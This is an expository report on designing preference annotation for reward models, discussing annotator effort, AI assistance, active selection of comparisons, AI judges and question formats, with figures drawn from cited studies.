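The developer can vary the reading time from one comparison to the next. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) studies auctions in which people bid on bundles of items. Eight items make 255 bundles, and a bidder could spend a long time valuing them all. The auctioneer therefore asks for rough bounds on the values first and refines them only where the result depends on it. In each bound-approximation query, the auctioneer asks a bidder to spend a little more time tightening the lower or upper bound on one bundle's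 value. The auctioneer stops once the bounds prove that no other way of dividing the items would be better.

In the simulations, an exact lower or upper bound takes one unit of effort. A fraction $d$ of a unit on a bundle worth $v$ gives a lower bound of $v\sqrt{d}$ or an upper bound of $(2 - \sqrt{d})v$. The auctioneer can prove that a bundle worth 100 beats one worth 20 with a quarter of a unit on each, which shows that the better bundle is worth at least 50 and the worse at most 30. If the worse bundle is worth 90, the proof takes about 1.8 units in total.

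With two bidders and eight items, the auctioneer used 230 units on average to find the best allocation, compared with 1,020 to get exact bounds on every bundle. The average fell to 172 when it could also ask which of two bundles a bidder preferred, with each such question counted as a tenth of a unit. Much of the benefit of such methods comes from ignoring bundles that can no longer affect the result. The auctioneer needed almost all the exact values when it asked for them in random order, but only 17 per cent of them with ten items when it asked only about bundles that could still be part of the best allocation.

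The valuations were computer-generated random numbers and the bounds were always correct, but a hurried annotator can be certain of something false. The auctioneer also requires proof, so it puts a lot of effort into deciding between nearly equal options. A developer may not need to do this, since confusing two nearly equal outputs does little harm.

In an annotation version, the annotator could give a quick label and then say whether she is sure. Suppose she is sure about half the comparisons. On those, quick labels match her considered view 80 per cent of the time and careful labels 90 per cent. On the other half, the rates are 50 and 80 per cent. The overall rates are still 65 per cent for quick labels and 85 per cent for careful ones.

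| Plan for 100 comparisons | Cost | Matching labels | Cost of each extra match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick labels only | $100 | 65 | |
| Careful reading of the 50 unsure ones | $300 | 80 | $13.33 |
| Careful reading of all 100 | $500 | 85 | $40 |

If a match is worth $30, the developer should pay for careful reading only where the annotator is unsure. But she may feel sure about the warm answer on ibuprofen, so the developer should also send a random sample of confident labels for careful reading. If many of them change, confidence is a bad way to decide which answers to read carefully.

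The developer can also vary how many labels each question gets. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a method that collects labels for an image until the estimated confidence in the answer is high enough. With fairly accurate simulated labellers, it needed 2.75 labels per image, compared with 4.78 for the next most efficient method. With less accurate labellers, it needed 4.07, compared with 5. Real labellers may share errors that a simulation leaves out.

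Jain and colleagues used an AI system's confidence, instead of the annotator's, to decide which sentences people should rate. Their system searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and they measured how often the ratings agreed. They accepted its verdict when agreement was above 62 per cent and used people for the other 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the total. On those, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. The combination was right on 89.3 per cent of all sentences, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone, because the AI's ratings tended to agree less often when it was wrong.

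### Time limits, reflection and discussion

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Stefan Larson and colleagues (2024) limited how long annotators could look at photographs of dogs before naming the breed. Thirty people trained on the ten breeds, passed a test and then saw each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, with no limit on the time to answer. Accuracy fell less when they could look for longer, and majority votes preserved the quality of the labels and helped to identify images that needed longer viewing. Participants preferred the shorter limits. These results may not extend to tasks such as finding a false claim about a drug interaction, which can take minutes, because a dog's breed is visible at a glance. Lim and colleagues also cite work in which students' reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and got worse under severe pressure.

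Asking annotators to show some of their reasoning seems to add little time when the task already requires careful reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to compare two long responses, and 455 seconds, or 9 per cent longer, when they also marked passages they liked or disliked. A developer that already pays for careful reading can therefore get the marked passages for little more.

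In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a more elaborate form of reflection. They asked 104 people to judge ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before judging, some read a short scenario and talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. The system turned the conversation into a first-person story they could consult while they worked. Everyone wrote reasons of at least 50 words, so the experiment tests the effect of the reflection, not of writing reasons.

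People who had reflected rated the posts as more harmful, at 3.12 on a five-point scale compared with 2.78. They also agreed with one another less. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.066 with reflection and 0.111 without. Munir and colleagues argue that reflection brought out people's different experiences and didn't just push everyone towards the answer the researchers seemed to want. But a general push towards harm could still explain some of the greater variety, because it could have spread the ratings more evenly across the scale. "Clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5 to 17.3 per cent, and "not harmful" ratings fell from 23.2 to 17.3 per cent. The researchers chose posts on which people's backgrounds were most likely to matter, and they expect smaller effects elsewhere.

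Discussion had the opposite effect on agreement in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). Two experts labelled examples separately and then discussed their disagreements, after which they agreed on nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3 per cent moved towards finding a contradiction, because one expert had spotted one that the other had missed. This suggests that the discussion corrected errors. If one expert had merely deferred to the other, there would be less reason to expect this pattern, unless the more persuasive expert was also the stricter one.

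When the question is about values, discussion can also change what the labels mean. Annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) discussed language that might be hostile to autistic people. Afterward they understood one another's perspectives better, preferred different labels and proposed a simpler set of categories. This finding is qualitative and does not measure accuracy.

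Simulated discussion has so far been a poor substitute for discussion between experts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave two AI agents the conflicting labels two experts had chosen for 336 utterances and had the agents debate for up to ten rounds. The agents reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time.

### Help from AI

An AI assistant can find evidence for an annotator or suggest an answer. Jain and colleagues compared several forms of help on the 280 sentences that their AI was unsure about. Unaided people were right 69.3 per cent of the time, while those who saw search results and quotations from websites were right 73.3 per cent of the time, a statistically significant improvement. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and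 significantly worse when it was wrong.

Evidence alone helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With evidence and majority voting, the combined system was right on 91.3 per cent of all sentences, up from 89.3. People took about 4 minutes to rate each sentence with this help. Unaided people took 2.4 minutes in the earlier experiment, but they rated the full set of sentences, which was easier, so the difference doesn't measure how much time the help added.

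The benefit disappeared when the team returned to the same pool of raters. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Raters completed 13 sentences an hour across the new experiments, compared with 25 in the first. Their greater practice or the extra time they took could explain the rise in unaided accuracy.

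Suggested labels had a much larger effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment in which 410 people identified themes in conversations about health and local communities. Some of them were given labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions didn't save time. On the health conversations, annotators took 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though some of that time went on an extra question about whether the suggestions helped. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident but did no better on questions that tested basic understanding.

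Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, annotators produced majority labels that overlapped with 40 per cent of them. When annotators saw the suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, and the theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 19 times, up from 4. Testing GPT-4 against the labels made with suggestions raised its score on a standard 0-to-1 measure of accuracy from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model's own labels hadn't changed.

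Annotators may also become less critical over time. The two who worked with AI suggestions in *The LLM Effect* (2024) questioned the labels at first but gradually grew comfortable with them. They still thought some labels were too broad and stressed that people needed to refine them.

Liu and colleagues found that giving annotators more help improved the reward model trained on their labels. The model's score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two outputs, by 1.1 when they were also told what kind of task it was and what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 with the full method, which included search engines and other language models. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on different but similar data. This is good evidence that better-informed labels can be worth paying for, but some of the full method's gain may come from annotators adopting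 the other models' opinions.

For the health comparison, the best aid may well be a page from a reliable drug reference, with no verdict on which output is better.

### Whether longer deliberation helps

Larson and Sandholm assume that more effort never makes a person's valuation worse. People who favour longer deliberation can point to the experts who found contradictions they had missed, and to the raters who became slower and more accurate. In these cases there was something to find, and more attention made people more likely to find it.

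The opposing view is that deliberation adds errors. People get tired, talk themselves into wrong answers and give too much weight to whatever they read last. Annotators in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) showed signs of fatigue after an hour, which is only enough time for six ten-minute labels. A whole group can go wrong if its members defer to the most confident person, and an AI assistant can mislead thousands of annotators in the same way.

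How people use their time probably matters more than how much they have. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how people read pairs of AI responses. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. People presumably go back and forth more when the choice is hard, so this doesn't show that doing so is harmful.

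The two sides also disagree about what counts as an error. A fact-checker's label is either right or wrong, so one can test whether extra time helps. But if a "considered view" means whatever someone thinks after ten minutes, careful labels match it better by definition, and the 85 per cent in the health example is no evidence that deliberation works. If an annotator in Munir's experiment saw a new harm after talking with the chatbot, she might have overlooked it before, or the conversation might have given her the idea.

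A developer could test whether deliberation brings annotators closer to a view they can stand by, by giving them the same accurate background material in different orders. It probably does if they start with different quick labels and end up agreeing with their own later judgements whatever the order. If the label depends on which page they read first, another eight minutes of deliberation will mostly reinforce the effect of the reading order. A week later, the developer could also show annotators their quick and deliberated labels, with the reasons for each but no sign of which came first, and ask which one they would keep.

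## Choosing which comparisons to ask people about

The developer in the health example can afford 6,000 careful labels, but its language model can generate millions of pairs of answers. Labeling many of those pairs would waste ten minutes of a careful reader's time. If one answer is gibberish, everyone will prefer the other, and the reward model probably already scores that one higher. Active selection, also called active learning, means looking for the pairs whose labels would improve the reward model most.

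The developer starts with a reward model trained on some randomly chosen labels, and then repeats a cycle:

1. The language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the developer forms candidate pairs from them.
2. The developer estimates how uncertain the reward model's prediction is for each pair. One way is to train several reward models on different random samples of the labels and measure how much their predictions differ.
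3. Annotators label the pairs that look most useful.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on the old and new labels together.
5. It stops when the money runs out, or when new labels no longer improve predictions on a separate set of random comparisons.

Retraining after every label would leave annotators waiting, so it makes sense to choose pairs in batches. But the 500 most uncertain pairs may all be versions of the same question, because whatever makes one of them uncertain makes the others uncertain too.

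### The information in one label

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers output A with probability $p = \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two scores. Let $y$ be 1 if she picks A and 0 if she picks B. The logarithm of the probability of her label is

$$\ell(g) = y \log p + (1 - y)\log(1 - p)$$

The slope of $\sigma$ is $p(1-p)$, so the first derivative of $\ell$ is $y - p$ and the second is $-p(1-p)$, whichever output she picks. The second derivative measures how sharply $\ell$ curves, and a sharper curve means that fewer values of the gap fit the label well. With the sign reversed, this is the Fisher information in one label:

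$$I(g) = p(1-p)$$

A label on a pair that splits annotators evenly provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.09 if 90 per cent of annotators prefer A. The standard error of the estimated gap between A and B after $n$ labels is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer A, so 100 labels give an error of 0.20 on the even pair and 0.33 on the lopsided one. Matching the precision of 100 labels on the even pair would take about 278 labels on the lopsided one.

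Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* build several selection methods on this formula. Their general advice is to measure where uncertainty is highest. But $p(1-p)$ is also the variance of the label, so the most informative questions have the noisiest answers. This noise is acceptable when the options are really tied, but not when annotators split evenly because they are guessing.

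If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of annotators click at random on the even pair, the information in each label falls to $0.25(1-\varepsilon)^2$. At 40 per cent, that is 0.09, the same as for the lopsided pair when everyone reads it carefully. Close comparisons also tend to take longer, which further reduces the information per dollar.

### Uncertainty that more labels can remove

Suppose the developer has trained ten reward models and looks at two pairs of responses. One pair contains two almost identical apologies, and all ten models give each apology a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The other contains two answers about a drug interaction. Five models give answer A a 90 per cent chance and five give it 10 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent for both pairs, but another label would be much more useful for the drug interaction, because it would help show which five models are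 right.

Statisticians call the uncertainty about the drug answers epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. The uncertainty about the apologies is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness or disagreement in the answers themselves. One can separate them using entropy, $H$, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 one:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each model's prediction})$$

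The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the apologies and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the drug answers. The formula therefore gives higher scores to pairs on which the model is uncertain but, as Stanford's slides put it, a person can give a clear answer.

A developer who selects pairs only by how close the predicted preference is to 50 per cent would treat both pairs as equally useful. Once annotators have labelled enough drug answers, the models' predictions for those pairs agree and the pairs drop down the list. But the predictions for the apologies stay at 50 per cent however many labels the developer buys, so the developer would keep selecting them, and ties and matters of taste can take up a growing share of the budget.

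Choosing comparisons on which reward models disagree can miss errors the models share. If all ten learned from hurried annotators who preferred a reassuring tone, they may all score the warm answer about ibuprofen higher. The developer will then see no uncertainty and won't ask a careful reader to compare the answers.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study an algorithm that receives prompts one at a time, proposes two answers to each and determines whether a person should compare them. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the best answer to any prompt scores higher than every worse one by at least a known amount, $\Delta$. A person compares the two answers only if they differ in ways that earlier comparisons have covered poorly.

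Under these assumptions, the number of questions is at most of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, no matter how many prompts arrive. With $d = 100$ features and a gap of $\Delta = 0.1$, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is a million, and halving the gap quadruples it. The true limit also depends on constants, so this figure isn't a forecast. But it shows how much the guarantee relies on there being no near-ties, and a language model can easily write two answers of almost equal quality.

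The guarantee doesn't cover the version that Ji and colleagues built for language models, which selects pairs with close predicted scores. It collects a label when the scores differ by less than 1.5, meaning that the higher-scoring response has less than about an 82 per cent predicted chance of being preferred. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its text and results fit this reading.) On other pairs, the model trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

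The team tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of about 62,000 already labeled pairs. The scores are averages over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO on every pair | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active selection with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
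| Active selection without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that their method beats DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had made nearly all its gains by 35,700 labels, and active selection without pseudo-labels scored slightly lower than that despite using more labels. The advantage therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than from choosing better questions. Compared with DPO on every pair, the full method scored higher on a test of common misconceptions (45.52 against 41.88) but lower on a broad test of subject knowledge (58.89 against 60.22), where it fell below the starting model. The average scores differ by fractions of a point, and the tables include no margins of error.

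Wu and Sun (2023) use random sampling to decide when to ask a person to compare two attempts by an agent that takes a series of actions. Their algorithm draws pairs of reward models at random from those that fit the labels so far and measures how much their estimates of the attempts' reward gap differ on average. If the average difference exceeds a threshold, the algorithm requests a comparison. This targets epistemic uncertainty, so the algorithm stops requesting comparisons of two attempts once it is clear that they are about equally good.

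Their main guarantee assumes that rewards and the agent's environment are both linear in known features. It bounds regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally. Over $T$ rounds, a threshold of $T^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ at most one half, keeps regret to about $T^{1-\beta}$ with about $T^{2\beta}$ questions. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds could mean 10,000 questions and a regret of 100, or 100 questions and a regret of 1,000.

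Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. Ji and colleagues get a limit that doesn't grow with $T$ only because they rule out near-ties. Wu and Sun's work is theoretical, but they make the practical suggestion of comparing an attempt by the newest version of the agent with one by an older version. As training makes the agent more predictable, two attempts by the same version become too similar to be worth comparing.

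### Planning the questions in advance

A developer can also choose a whole set of questions before anyone answers them. This is the approach of optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics. Let $v$ be the variance of the estimated score gap for a pair, so that a large $v$ means the gap is poorly known. The slides from Stanford give the gain from one more label as

$$\log\left(1 + p(1-p)\,v\right)$$

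| Pair | $p$ | $v$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-tie on a familiar topic | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A near-tie on an unfamiliar topic | 0.5 | 4 | 0.69 |
| A likely winner on an unfamiliar topic | 0.9 | 4 | 0.31 |

A label on the lopsided pair about an unfamiliar topic gains about 12 times as much as a label on the near-tie about a familiar one. Asking 500 versions of the same question also scores poorly under the formula, because each label reduces the gain from the next. After one label on the unfamiliar near-tie, $v$ falls from 4 to 2, and a second label gains only 0.41.

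Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, apply this idea to lists of answers that annotators rank. They assume that scores are linear in $d$ known features and that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. Since they don't know $p$ in advance, they choose lists using only the lists' features. Their method sets how often to ask about each list to shrink the range of plausible feature weights as much as possible.

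For $d$ features, the plan never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different lists. With 36 features that is 666, even if the developer has millions to choose from. After $n$ questions, the largest squared prediction error on any list falls in proportion to $d^2/n$, with an additional factor that depends on the length of the lists. Random sampling has no such guarantee. If only one question in 2,000 involves a particular feature, random sampling will rarely ask it, while the plan will ask it much more often.

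Because the plan doesn't depend on how annotators respond, the developer can send out all the questions at once. The team tried a more adaptive version but saw no benefit when annotators compared two answers at a time.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared how many rankings each method needed to order answers equally well. On artificial data, the design needed 60 rankings and the best alternatives needed 100. On 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a public dataset, it needed 150 and the closest rival, another active method, needed 500. On 2,000 questions with two answers each from Anthropic's preference data, it needed 300 and the closest rivals, which included random sampling, needed 1,000.

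These are savings of 40 to 70 per cent, but the annotators were simulated. For the two public datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues reduced each question and answer to six or ten numbers, fitted a preference model to the recorded choices and used that model to generate the simulated annotators' responses. The simulated annotators therefore behaved exactly as the method assumes. The researchers left training reward models for language models to future work.

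When people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, the agent has to produce the behaviour before the developer can choose which pairs to ask about. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses randomised exploration to generate varied attempts and optimal design to choose among them. The algorithm collects pairs without asking anyone until the batch would add enough information. It then picks the most informative pairs one by one, and stops early if the chosen pairs already provide as much information as asking about every pair in the batch once.

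They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, linear rewards and a reliable method for training the agent on any given reward. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so annotators can label many pairs in parallel. But this doesn't guarantee fewer questions. The result by Sekhari and colleagues implies that, with regret this low, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case.

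Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithm on balancing a pole on a moving cart, again with simulated preferences. With at most 150 comparisons, it did about as well as training on the true reward. The version that used optimal design needed the fewest comparisons. This is a useful check that the algorithm works, but a reward for health advice would be much harder to learn.

### Whether good choices can save 80 per cent

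The Stanford slides claim that well-chosen comparisons can save 80 per cent of annotation cost, but cite no experiment for the figure. Another set of course slides, *Active Learning & LLM Annotators* (2025), says that active learning in general typically saves 30 to 70 per cent of labels.

The rate at which annotators disagree on random pairs limits how much a developer can reduce the number of labels it needs by choosing close pairs. If annotators share the same preferences, each picks the first option in a pair with the same probability $p$, and two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A label carries $p(1-p)$ units of information, so the average is half the rate of disagreement. If annotators disagree on 30 per cent of random pairs, a random label carries 0.15 units on average, compared with 0.25 for a perfect tie. Even if the developer found only perfect ties, it would need only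 40 per cent fewer labels. For it to need 80 per cent fewer, annotators would have to disagree on just 10 per cent of random pairs.

The developer can save more only by avoiding questions whose answers could be predicted from other labels. The saving can be very large when a preference depends on only a few numbers. In one example from the slides, a doctor has to decide how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. If the doctor answers reliably, each well-chosen question halves the range of possible values, so seven questions narrow it to less than 1 per cent of its original width. Estimating the value without this search would take on the order of 10,000 questions, according to the slides' formula. But preferences about health advice depend on far more than one number, and annotators' answers are noisy.

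Asking for fewer labels saves less money if the chosen comparisons take longer to read. If they take twice as long, 70 per cent fewer labels cut the cost by only 40 per cent. For language models, nothing here establishes a saving of 80 per cent, and the best evidence for even 70 per cent comes from simulated annotators.

### Random selection on language models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection while training four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. They used online DPO, in which the current model keeps generating new answers to compare. Their active method first picked the prompts on which the model's outputs were least predictable. From the answers to those prompts, it then chose the pairs with the largest predicted gap, avoiding the close comparisons that Ji and colleagues look for. AI judges supplied the labels.

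Active selection gave little or no consistent advantage. In the tests on Qwen3-1.7B, it didn't significantly improve how often the trained model beat its starting version, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge it did worse than random selection. Each cycle of selecting and training also took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one setting where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B learned to avoid harmful answers, random selection sometimes severely damaged the model's general abilities. Average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models in this test.

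Oh and colleagues think random selection does well because answers from the current model are already relevant and varied, so it can learn something from most pairs. They also suggest that modern models already have much of what they need from pretraining, so active selection adds less. The gain from active selection should also shrink when the budget covers most of the available pairs, or when the uncertainty estimates are too poor to identify the useful ones. According to the Stanford slides, the gain should be largest with varied prompts, a large pool of pairs and a budget of fewer than 10,000 labels.

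This test covered only one selection method on fairly small models, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from optimal design or from choosing by disagreement between reward models. Wu and Sun also cite a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues in which active learning reduced the number of labels needed and improved the reward model. The extra computing is hard to justify when an AI label costs a cent or two, but it could be worth paying for when a doctor's label costs $50, if it reliably improves the choice of questions.

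### Sending some comparisons to an AI judge

The developer can also decide who should answer each question. An AI judge could label the pairs it finds easy and leave the rest to people. When Jain and colleagues divided fact-checking this way, sending the least certain 15 per cent of sentences to people raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues plan with prices of 50 cents per human rating and 5 cents per pair for the AI. At those prices, applying the same split to 10,000 comparisons, with five human ratings on each pair that goes to people, would cost $4,250, compared with $25,000 for five human ratings on every pair. People would add about 160 correct labels, at roughly $23 each. Fact-checking has right answers, though, and an AI judge may be less reliable on questions of taste.

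A pair should go to a person if the improvement in accuracy is worth more than the extra cost. Take the $5 careful labels from the health example, which are right 85 per cent of the time, and suppose again that a correct label is worth $30. If an AI label costs 5 cents and is right with probability $q$, the developer should ask a person when

$$(0.85 - q) \times 30 > 4.95$$

or when $q$ is below about 68 per cent. If people would be right only 60 per cent of the time on a particular kind of pair, it isn't worth asking them even when the AI is guessing. The developer therefore needs to know how accurate people are on difficult pairs, as well as how accurate the AI is.

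Sending people only the comparisons that an AI judge is unsure about also requires the judge's confidence to be reliable. Suppose the judge is confident about 8,500 of 10,000 comparisons and wrong about 5 per cent of those. No person will see those 425 errors. If many of them favour reassuring answers, the reward model will learn to favour reassurance too. If the reward model's scores then help decide which pairs people see, even fewer pairs with this error will reach annotators in the next round. *Active Learning & LLM Annotators* lists this self-confirming feedback loop, along with gaps in coverage, among the risks of using AI annotators.

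Training on pseudo-labels carries the same risk, because the model learns from its own confident mistakes. A weak judge can also be misleading. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, models trained with the weakest judge often won more than 90 per cent of comparisons when that judge scored them, but their accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points.

The simplest protection is to send people a random sample of the confident pairs. A 5 per cent sample of the 8,500 pairs is 425, which would reveal about 21 errors if the true error rate is 5 per cent. This is enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 2 percentage points, but it could easily miss a narrow problem. If only 40 of the confident pairs involve drug interactions, the sample will contain about two of them. The developer should therefore sample more heavily from topics where mistakes are dangerous.

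### Signs of bad selection

The developer can reserve part of every batch, perhaps a fifth, for randomly chosen pairs. Comparing these with the actively selected ones makes several problems easier to spot.

Comparing the topics of the selected pairs with those of users' prompts can reveal skewed coverage. If drug interactions make up 5 per cent of prompts and 40 per cent of selected pairs, that may be sensible, because the reward model may be worst at them. A topic that almost never appears among the selected pairs is more worrying. If the first labels included no questions about children's doses, the reward models might all make the same mistake about them and never show any uncertainty.

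Annotators should disagree more on selected pairs than on random ones, since many selection methods favour close comparisons. But if their disagreement rises from one batch to the next while the retrained reward models remain just as uncertain about similar pairs, the developer is probably paying for ties, vague questions or guesses. The developer can look at a sample of those pairs and either rewrite the question or exclude such pairs.

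The most important check is whether selecting comparisons improves a reward model's predictions on random comparisons kept out of training. The developer should train one model on labels for the selected comparisons and another on the same number of labels for random ones, then test both on the same held-out set. This set should reflect what users ask, and people should label all of it, including the pairs on which an AI judge is confident. With 1,000 held-out comparisons and an accuracy of about 70 per cent, each model's score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so detecting a small gain takes a larger set or repeated runs. If the model trained on the selected comparisons still does no better, the developer should go back to choosing pairs at random.

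## Choosing the form of the question and recording response time

Nearly all the selection methods so far have the annotator say which of two outputs is better. A developer could instead ask for a score, a ranking, a rule or an explanation. The software can also record how long the annotator takes to answer, which requires almost no extra effort and may show how strong her preference is.

### What each form reveals

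A comparison is easy to answer because the annotator needs no scale and only has to decide which ibuprofen answer she would rather the patient read. But her label is the same whether she thinks the warm answer is slightly worse or dangerous. Ratings can show the difference, for example as 40 against 60 or 5 against 95, if she uses the scale consistently. The annotator who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 clearly didn't. Scoring everything 20 points higher after lunch would also change an annotator's ratings, without changing which answers she prefers.

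Rankings save reading time. Suppose it takes a minute to read an output and 15 seconds to decide between two. Three separate comparisons take 6.75 minutes, because the annotator reads six outputs. Ranking three outputs also compares three pairs, but takes only 3.75 minutes. But the three pairs share outputs, so if she misreads one output, she may get two pairs wrong.

| Form | What an answer reveals | What it demands of the annotator | Main weakness |
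|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two outputs is better | Reading two outputs | One answer gives no measure of strength |
| Rating | How good an output is | Keeping a steady scale | People use scales differently |
| Ranking | The order of several outputs | Reading and remembering them all | One misreading affects several pairs |
| Stated rule | What she wants in many cases | Foreseeing those cases | Rules conflict and leave gaps |
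| Open question | Her reasons, including ones the developer hadn't considered | Putting a view into words | Someone has to interpret the answer |

A rule such as "warn about drug interactions" could settle thousands of comparisons at once. But it could also fill every answer with unnecessary warnings, and the annotator may not foresee this problem until she sees an example.

### Information per unit of cost

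When one question reveals more than another but takes more effort, a natural way to compare them is to divide the information by the effort. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) applies this to multi-objective optimisation, where software searches for a design that balances goals such as price and weight without knowing how much the decision-maker cares about each.

QUIVER can ask for a comparison or for an indifference adjustment, which means changing one feature until two options are equally good. For example, if design A is $500 cheaper than design B, QUIVER can ask how much heavier A would have to be for the decision-maker to like them equally. An answer of 20 kilograms gives her exchange rate between weight and money, whereas a comparison shows only whether she would accept a particular amount of extra weight to save $500.

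The program keeps 2,048 guesses about the decision-maker's weights, each with a probability. Before asking a question, it simulates possible answers and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty on average. It prefers an adjustment to a comparison when

$$\frac{\text{information from adjustment}}{\text{information from comparison}} > \frac{\text{cost of adjustment}}{\text{cost of comparison}}$$

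Burnat sets the cost ratio of an adjustment to a comparison at 1.15, based on an experiment in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15 per cent more time and effort for adjustments. At that ratio, an adjustment that would provide 0.7 bits yields 0.61 bits per unit of cost, so it is a better choice than a comparison that would provide 0.5 bits. If the adjustment took twice as much time and effort as the comparison, it would yield only 0.35 bits per unit, and the comparison would be the better choice.

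In the tests, QUIVER could also use part of its budget to evaluate a new design. On the hardest problem, its final recommendation fell short of the best design by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.77 for a version that asked no questions and 3.90 for versions limited to one form of question. Adjustments made up 35 per cent of QUIVER's questions on that problem and 13 to 20 per cent on easier ones.

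This is weak evidence for mixing question forms. The averages come from five runs, and QUIVER's results had a standard deviation of 1.4. The comparisons-only and adjustments-only versions had identical average shortfalls on both of the harder problems, so the form of the question made no visible difference there. Those versions also asked 347 to 400 questions about randomly chosen pairs. QUIVER asked roughly 36 questions, chose pairs whose answers were uncertain, and spent most of its budget on evaluating designs. Any of these differences could explain its advantage.

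The decision-makers were also simulated. Burnat suggests that richer questions could reduce the cost of RLHF, especially late in training, when most outputs are good, but this extrapolates from design problems with numerical goals. A developer could ask an annotator how much longer the ibuprofen answer with the warning could get before she preferred the other one. She might find this question much more than 15 per cent harder than picking an answer.

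### Interviews conducted by a language model

Open questions used to require a human interviewer. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 conduct the interviews, a method they call generative active task elicitation. They wanted to combine the freedom of written instructions with the follow-up questions of active learning. For example, someone who writes that she likes articles about tennis might want tournament reports or help with her serve, and an interviewer can ask which.

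GPT-4 saw a description of the task and the conversation so far, and then wrote the next question. In one version it invented examples for the person to judge, in another it asked yes-or-no questions, and in a third it asked open ones. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict how the person would answer a set of test cases, which the person also answered. The 388 participants each did one of three tasks:

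- They judged whether they would like 16 online articles.
- They judged whether it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 different situations.
- They judged whether 54 email addresses were well formed.

The team measured the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answers, and how much that probability improved with each minute of the interview. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing instructions. In the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or to cover varied topics.

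Open questions led to significantly better predictions than written instructions in the article and email tasks, and did about as well in the moral task. They also did better than both kinds of labelled examples in the article task. In the email task, though, only the version with invented examples did significantly better than no interview. On a scale from 1 to 7, people generally rated the interviews less mentally demanding than writing instructions, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

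Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, and each interview produced a model of one person's preferences rather than a reward model for many users. But at the health example's rate of $30 an hour, a five-minute interview costs $2.50, half as much as a careful label. Before writing the labelling instructions, a developer could use such interviews to check how annotators understand a word like "helpful".

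An interviewer can also influence people's views. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing interviewed participants with those who wrote instructions, and found that similar shares of each group answered yes to each test question. This suggests that the interviews didn't push people's answers in one general direction, but the comparison would miss changes that cancel out, such as some people becoming stricter about theft and others more lenient.

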